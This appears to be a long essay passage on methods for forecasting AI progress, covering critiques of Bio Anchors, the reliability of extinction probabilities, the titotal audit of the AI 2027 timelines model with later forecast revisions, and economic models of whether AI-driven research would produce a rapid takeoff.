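The critics and defenders also disagree about averaging the anchors. Alexander argues that the most extreme anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the most plausible one remains. One of the extremes is Cotra's evolutionary anchor, in which nearly all of the computation takes place in nematode worms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this averaging to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance of the Second Coming on one side and a 10% chance of helpful aliens on the other. These also cancel out, but a prime minister would still have doubts about the 2.5%.

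The same essay explains when multiplying rough guesses works. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, which is often good enough. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, the product will be far off even if the other four are good. The method therefore requires some knowledge of every input, and Yudkowsky complained that nobody had any for the most important one.

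Alexander finds the history encouraging because an extended version of the model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's figures. This is weak evidence for the model's structure. AGI hasn't arrived, so the corrected date matches current opinion rather than an observed event, and the correction used data from after the original forecast. Yudkowsky's argument now seems to have pointed in the right direction, but a planner could not have got a date from it.

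In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She gave about five reasons, and none of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Her forecast improved before anyone had established which of its inputs was most wrong.

### Leaving a factor out

Dropping a factor from a model for lack of data gives the same answer as assuming the factor has no effect. Bio Anchors left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. When Tom Davidson added it in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. The original model had therefore contained an unstated assumption that made its median ten years later.

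The reviewer can rightly answer that ten years of Davidson's forecast now depend on an effect that nobody had measured, and that a modeller who is free to add guessed factors can reach almost any date. The modeller should publish the result with and without the factor, so that readers can see how much the guess changes it. The same applies to the guesses in the *AI 2027* model and to the returns to research in models of takeoff.

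### Probabilities that nobody can justify

The most thorough case against using such numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

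A probability estimate can rest on a reference class or a tested theory. Insurers can estimate the risk that a driver will crash because they have records of many similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, though none has occurred in recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, which leaves personal judgment. A forecaster can support that judgment with a track record.

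People's judgments vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more.

Track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows and reports the true probability of every event, and the other does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. The second might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, a ten-thousandfold exaggeration. But the two differ on only about 1% of events, and by at most one percentage point on each. With the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better. With the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, it would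 take about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they do object to governments using them to justify restrictions. They argue that a liberal state owes its citizens an explanation for limiting their freedom, and that "a forecaster feels that it's 10%" doesn't count as an explanation.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that everybody forecasts, whether or not they use numbers. Forecasters give the same answer to people who won't name a date. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks how much it would increase. A reader similarly commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the risk is too uncertain to justify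 restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support a confident claim that restrictions would backfire.

This reply doesn't show that anyone's numbers are reliable. A government that turns down a safety programme has implicitly judged the risk to be below some level, but it need not know whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that those two figures would justify very different policies, and that no available evidence can show which is correct.

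### From extinction to timelines

Track records are more useful for judging forecasts of AI timelines than forecasts of extinction. Extinction estimates are hard to score because they are often tiny, while the disputed probabilities for AGI are more like 20% or 50%. Suppose that each event in a series has a 20% chance of happening, and that one forecaster says 20% and another says 30%. After about 170 independent events, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Forecasters can answer that many questions about AI in a few years, although the answers won't be fully independent, because one burst of progress can decide dozens of them.

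Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and think past success at them is evidence of future success. They object to forecasts of AGI dates because the questions are too easy. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, because the question only required good results in graduate exams, but thought it meant little for policy.

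Their objection about theory applies fully here. They single out forecasts based on the brain's computing capacity, and call the assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid models. What happened to Bio Anchors supports their doubts about reliability, but fits less well with their suspicion that forecasters exaggerate. They suggest that people who join the field already believe in AI's power, which would lead to dates that are too early. Cotra's date now looks too late, and it would have given a government that relied on it a reason to wait.

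### Who has to prove what

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma". This is partly a dispute about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

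If preparing for early AGI costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it pays on average when the probability of early AGI is above *C* ÷ *L*. With a cost of $1 billion and a loss of $50 billion, the threshold is 2%. A sceptic who accepts those two figures but refuses to prepare is acting as if the probability is below 2%.

But *L* is usually a guess too. If a forecaster sets it high enough, the threshold falls to almost nothing and any precaution looks worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of the argument that preparing for short timelines is always safer. They add that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions it prevented.

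They recommend measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as government expertise in testing AI. For other measures, the evidence they require depends on the policy. Security measures should follow as soon as a model has a dangerous ability, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on the policy's downsides and how easily a government can reverse it. A poorly supported probability estimate of 10% is enough to justify inspecting AI companies' models, but not banning them, at least until someone has shown where the estimate comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasts need less justification if the policy is preparation for economic disruption.

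### Tests that both sides can accept

Neither side has a good reason to object to labelling guesses. Cotra labelled hers unusually well, but it didn't help much because people quoted the headline date without the labels. A label is more useful if it includes a figure for how much the guess affects the result.

Sensitivity analysis supplies that figure. The analyst changes one input at a time, as in the table above, and then several together, because errors in the same direction compound. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and provided controls for changing them. But Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that her model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Using distributions would have increased the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave to an early date. With single values, it gave less than a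 10% chance to timelines as short as the median that Alexander considers current.

Ranges can show how uncertain a forecast is. In the simplified calculation, if growth is anywhere from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year and the distance is anywhere from nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, the date falls between 2029 and 2047. A range is still a judgment, and a forecaster can make it too narrow, but critics can dispute its endpoints instead of dismissing the whole forecast.

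Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their estimates. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that would undermine long timelines: AI that completes several-week software projects by itself, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first has come much closer since their review appeared in April 2026, at least on benchmark tasks. People with short timelines should make similar commitments, such as moving their forecasts later if time horizons go back to doubling every seven months.

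In their review, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks most of what would make such checks routine. They compare it with climate modelling, where large groups have spent decades building rival models and testing them against each other. For AGI forecasting, they call for independent replication of Bio Anchors and its successors, models with different structures, and teams to find the conditions under which a forecast fails. They also recommend a common record of the assumptions in each model. Without one, it's hard to tell whether two models agree because both are right or because they rest on the same guess.

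The review also recommends more conditional forecasts. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance is of little use to an official who needs to know whether a particular policy would make that chance 10% or 30%. The review rates the available evidence by how consistent and independent it is, with a high rating for trends in computing power and investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computation and data), and low for specific dates.

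## Auditing a forecasting model: the AI 2027 timelines dispute

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal gave the timelines model behind *AI 2027* much of the outside checking that Sarma and colleagues call for. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) checked the code, redrew the curves and ran them backwards in time.

titotal had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and the combination of a gripping story with research appendices seemed to persuade many of them. Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what the model did, and disagree about what it was worth.

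### What the model calculated

According to titotal, the April 2025 model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, each supplied their own inputs.

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. The forecaster picks a starting horizon, a growth curve and the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, then calculates how many months it would take to get from the first horizon to the second. The method adds a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

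| Input | Central value | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | None |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months (80% interval) |
| How much shorter each later doubling is | 10% | None |
| Horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Yes |
| Present speedup of research from AI | 1.1 | About 1.03 to 1.3 |

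The 10% applies only to the "superexponential" curve, to which each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability. They gave about another 40% to an exponential curve with a constant doubling time, and the rest to slower growth. The simulation drew a value for every uncertain input, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts later, when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from METR. It then estimates how long the time horizon will take to reach about half a month, and adds an estimated delay for each remaining obstacle, such as handling large and complex software projects. Using the central estimates, titotal put the time-horizon step at about 18 months and the obstacles at 24.5 months.

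### The curve that reaches infinity

"Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and infinitely many curves fit that description. The forecasters described their curve in a sentence but gave no equation, so titotal derived one.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The first *n* of them take

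4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. This means infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. The equation fails beyond that point, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

The table shows how long the curve takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, not counting any speedup of research. Lifland's threshold is ten years, or 20,000 working hours, and Jurkovic's is a month and a half, or about 250.

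| From | To | Doublings | At a constant 4.5 months | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs 36 more doublings, but they add only eight months because the later doublings are so short, with the fiftieth taking less than a day.

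A Reddit user had tried this on the actual simulation. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who mostly defended the forecasters, agreed that this showed something was wrong. But in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he argued that the acceleration was supposed to start only once AI could do tasks that take several minutes. On this view, a run that starts from nanosecond-long tasks uses the model outside its range, and nonsensical results beyond the infinity point are forgivable in a model of a singularity.

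That is a fair reply about nanoseconds, since nobody thinks AI is that bad. The test is still useful because it shows that, once a run uses this curve, the date depends heavily on the first doubling time and on the 10% by which each later doubling shortens, and much less on how far AI has to go. Yet the forecasters gave the 10% no range. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 51 months if the figure is 5%, and 28 months if it is 15%.

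### The case for acceleration

One of the forecasters' four arguments for superexponential growth was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. But titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite. If older models sat unreleased for longer, the gaps between generations were longer than the gaps between their release dates, and recent progress was slower than it looked.

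They also cited METR's finding that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every seven months over the longer period. This is evidence of faster growth, but it fits a one-off switch to a faster exponential as well as it fits continuing acceleration. The forecasters also offered, without fully endorsing it, the argument that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually.

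The remaining argument, which is the most important, is that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. The forecasters guessed that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of those stretches is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess matches a 10% reduction per doubling. Mowshowitz found it plausible, because somebody who can sustain an effort reliably for a year has already solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. titotal doubted it, especially for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

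In a later exchange, titotal asked what would physically cause the last doublings. With the model's central inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and AI's own contribution to research can't be the cause because the model accounts for it separately. This seems to be the best objection to the curve. The human analogy may explain why later doublings get easier, but not why they would take almost no time.

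### Running the model backwards

The simulation represents AI's help with research as a multiplier on the speed of progress. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder milestone. A *backcast* applies the same formula to past years, and the results should be sensible there too, since nothing in the formula is specific to 2025.

titotal's backcast implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The forecasters had chosen the starting value of 1.1 to match that estimate, but they overlooked what the formula does before the start date. It takes the multiplier below 1, as if researchers in 2022 had been slower than researchers with no AI at all. To make the formula agree with Jurkovic, the multiplier would have to reach just 1.17 when the superhuman coder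 arrives, which is hardly an acceleration.

Mowshowitz called this objection technically correct but questioned how much it mattered. AI agents may be nearly useless until they cross some threshold and very useful soon after. If so, a small speedup in the past is compatible with a large one in the future. But the model had no such threshold, so Mowshowitz also thought it needed reworking. Without the speedups, Lifland's median from the preferred method was four years later.

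One reader suggested treating progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. The group's August 2026 uplift model works this way, because only uplift minus one grows. Running the model backwards from Kokotajlo's inputs gives an uplift of about 1.01 three years earlier, and the uplift can never fall below 1.

### A fit that fed nothing and a graph from nowhere

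The appendix for the preferred method showed a logistic curve through past RE-Bench scores, which reaches the best human score of 1.5 in 2026 or early 2027. The forecasters assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that moving this ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the best human score.

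Then titotal looked for the fit in the code and found that the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had typed in their own ranges for the date:

| Source of the date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit shown in the appendix | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

Lifland said that the fit had "informed" these ranges. At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving the ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but still argued that a reader would have assumed the dates came from the fit.

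The other discrepancy was in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed METR's data with a steepening curve leading to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, presented a version of the graph as the scenario's prediction. Kokotajlo also shared a version as weak evidence that a new model was following the predicted curve.

The model had not produced that curve, and Lifland confirmed that it was only "meant to give a rough sense". According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The original version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted the simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve was not representative of them, so a data point that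 lands on that curve is not evidence for or against the model.

### Two curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points METR had at the time. The first was the superexponential, whose adjustable numbers were the starting horizon, the first doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks. The second was an exponential whose exponent is a quadratic function of time, which also has three adjustable numbers. The two curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months.

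titotal then listed six curves that somebody could defend with a plausible story, while endorsing none of them. These are the dates at which they reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
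| Quadratic exponent | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves have since missed the lower threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the general point and thought forecasters, if anything, understate this uncertainty. But he noted that the AI 2027 forecasters had not chosen most of their inputs to fit the 11 points, so counting every input as a free parameter exaggerates their freedom.

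### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo on the day the critique appeared, and awarded titotal $500 under the group's rewards for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and dropped the argument about release dates. They found it plausible that RE-Bench didn't belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons. They also promised to explain that even the "exponential" case becomes superexponential once AI speeds up research, and that the RE-Bench dates had been adjusted using judgment.

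Their reply initially said that none of this would significantly move their median. Lifland later edited it to say that it plausibly would.

The forecasters conceded much less about their method. They would have liked more empirical validation, but said it wasn't feasible for a model that included all the highly relevant factors, and they preferred making a best guess about such a factor to leaving it out. Lifland was "strongly in favor" of using intuition to adjust the output of a fit. The forecasters had good reason to overrule the fit for the RE-Bench ceiling, because an unconstrained fit puts the maximum score at about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions already score 1.0.

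The AI 2027 forecasters called their choice of superexponential curve "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's quadratic alternative less plausible. They had not looked closely at the criticism of the research speedups, but the speedups still seemed intuitively reasonable to them. They stood by their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the model, which moved its medians to 2029 and 2030 and replaced its fixed 10% parameter with a range. The revised model still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Ruling out the superexponential curve but accepting the other assumptions would still give a chance above 10%.

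They also thought the model was probably the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed readers where the scenario's dates came from and gave critics something to improve on.

In the 2025 discussion that followed, one critic suspected that the forecasters had tuned the technical details to support what they already believed. Lifland said he had tried not to, but thought it had probably happened to some extent, and he agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the model had influenced Kokotajlo's beliefs. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, according to AXRP's interview with Lifland, but Kokotajlo then moved to 2028, which Lifland attributed in large part to the model.

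### Errors and standards

Several of the objections concern errors that don't depend on anyone's philosophy of forecasting. The graph misrepresented the model, the argument about release dates had the wrong sign, and the write-up gave a false impression of what the RE-Bench fit was for. The forecasters also gave no range for the 10%, although their own method was to give uncertain inputs a range, and the backcast contradicted one of their estimates.

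Correcting the code could not have settled the disagreement over what standard of validation the model should meet. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone uses it to make decisions. Mowshowitz replied that titotal, a physicist, was judging AI forecasts by the standards of physics, and that people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a model meets those standards.

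In 2025 no data could show whether doublings would get easier, so including some acceleration in the disputed curve was a judgment call. But the forecasters could have calculated before publishing that the curve reached infinity after 45 months whatever the starting point, and they should have either defended that result or chosen another curve.

Other readers argued over what to do with a flawed model. Ben West, commenting on titotal's post, asked which less flawed model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis recommended a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, with very little weight on this one. Another commenter argued that having a model isn't always better than having none, citing Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. titotal declined to offer an alternative and advised people to choose plans that can survive being badly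 wrong about AI. Lifland mostly agreed with that advice, but thought it hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome is, and noted that titotal had given no probability for AGI by 2030.

The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that this *was* peer review. It worked in that a stranger found real faults and the forecasters corrected them, but it took eleven weeks and, by titotal's account, happened only because the scenario had gone viral. The forecasters said hundreds of people had given feedback on the text before publication, but none of them caught the faults in the graph or the backcast. A reviewer with a week and the code would probably have caught both.

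### What changed afterwards

The AI Futures Project released a new model on 31 December 2025. That month it also added a disclaimer to the old forecast, acknowledging that the forecast had relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland had considered adding such a notice in June but hesitated, partly because he feared outsiders would then dismiss the forecast as useless.

The new model forecast the "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. It still used METR's time horizons and still depended heavily on how much easier each doubling gets. METR says this parameter alone can move the automated coder's forecast arrival between 2028 and 2050.

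By August 2026 the group itself was calling the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, which leads to vastly different predictions, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. titotal had made a similar argument 14 months earlier. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift and also uses AI companies' revenue.

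Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on his guesses. He did choose his inputs before seeing the results, whereas Lifland settled on his after seeing the output of a simplified uplift model.

The medians for the automated coder moved earlier throughout the year:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
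|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from a news summary, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Some of the shift in April came from Kokotajlo changing his mind rather than from a measurement. He had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, and now thought one year would be enough. That removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

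The ranges around these medians remained very wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced a much larger change. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The term means roughly an AI that, working alone, would be worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. The group now estimated that the speedup from AI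 was five months ahead of the scenario.

The biggest reason was METR's central estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues use.

Both the 1.9 and the 80% share are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, the 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. With the 80% share unchanged, that wider range puts the speedup from AI between 1.08 and 2.5. METR stressed that the 80% is very uncertain. It also judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but removed the specific evidence for this from the public version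 of its report.

The speedup was also unlikely under the group's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

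Filtering the runs is a sound way to learn from new data if the model's structure is right. But when an event had such a low probability under the model, the structure may be wrong, and then the few surviving runs are a poor guide. The group looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly because of the urgency, and warned of possible modelling errors that it thought were very unlikely to change the overall picture.

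Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, and wondered why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own progress.

The new forecast returns to 2027, but it rests on different evidence, so it doesn't show that the 2025 curve was right. It is also harder to audit in one important respect, because outsiders can't see the evidence behind the claim about training compute. With the old model, titotal could download the code and compare the curves with METR's published horizons.

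## Testing the argument for a rapid takeoff

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the takeoff could still be slow. The usual argument for a fast takeoff starts with AI taking over AI research. A better AI does that research faster, so it builds a still better AI sooner, and progress accelerates. The last step is doubtful because improvements may also get harder to find. If they get harder to find quickly enough, better researchers will only keep progress from slowing down.

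### From Good to Hanson and Yudkowsky

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". According to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the phrase is one of the few in this field that later writers kept.

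Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good's argument assumes that the step can be repeated. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about rapid takeoff for weeks on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought economic history was a poor guide to a machine that rewrites its own code, because each improvement also changes the system making the improvements. He expected such a machine's progress either to stall or to accelerate explosively, since a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already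 tested on past growth. Much of the debate, later collected in a book, was about method, as in Hanson's essay "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky's reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?".

Whether takeoff would be rapid remained unsettled, but the question later became more precise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a machine gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Economists have a standard equation for returns of this kind.

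### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, usually measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. Let *L* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

growth = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time the software doubles in efficiency.

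If AI supplies the research effort on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes growth proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β(1−*r*)) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

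| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 81 months | 242 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 46 months | 70 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23 months | 24 months |

An *r* slightly above 1 does not produce an explosion in any everyday sense. At *r* = 1.2, software takes almost four years to become 32 times as efficient, compared with five years without acceleration. A lower β would make the difference even smaller. So a gradual takeoff doesn't require the fine-tuning that Yudkowsky thought it did, at least over the first few doublings.

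Taken literally, the equation also gives infinitely efficient software at a finite date for any *r* above 1 (in less than eight years if *r* is 1.2). Ord doubts that anybody working on these models believes this. He points out that the equation lets AI improve continuously, but a real AI has to train its successor, which takes time. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. If it can't fall below a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year, so software can't become infinitely efficient at a finite date however large each improvement is, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

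People also disagree about what the equation leaves out. It describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries that the equation may overstate the explosion. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same objection applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

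### Estimating r

Nobody has to measure λ and β separately to estimate *r*. In a period when software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of software. Therefore

*r* = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson (2025) used this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, estimates that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff grow 2.4-fold. As continuous annual rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

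Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Davidson and Houlden published one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and Ho and Whitfill published two in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in 2024.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
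| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. A reader could reasonably conclude that progress might accelerate, though even that may overstate what the data support.

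One weakness is that measuring effort by headcount assumes every employee is equally useful and ignores the computing power they use for experiments, which has also grown enormously. Suppose that effort depends equally on staff, growing 2.4-fold a year, and on computing power, growing fourfold. Effort then grows about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's *r* falls from 1.07 to 0.82 solely because computing power is now counted as an input.

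The measure of software progress is worse. Tadepalli reports that published figures differ by a factor of about ten. The most relevant figure comes from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Used alone, it would give an *r* of 1.36. Because it rests on few models over a short period, Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates of progress in training efficiency, which gave the *r* of 1.07. Varying only software progress across its plausible range gives an *r* anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3.

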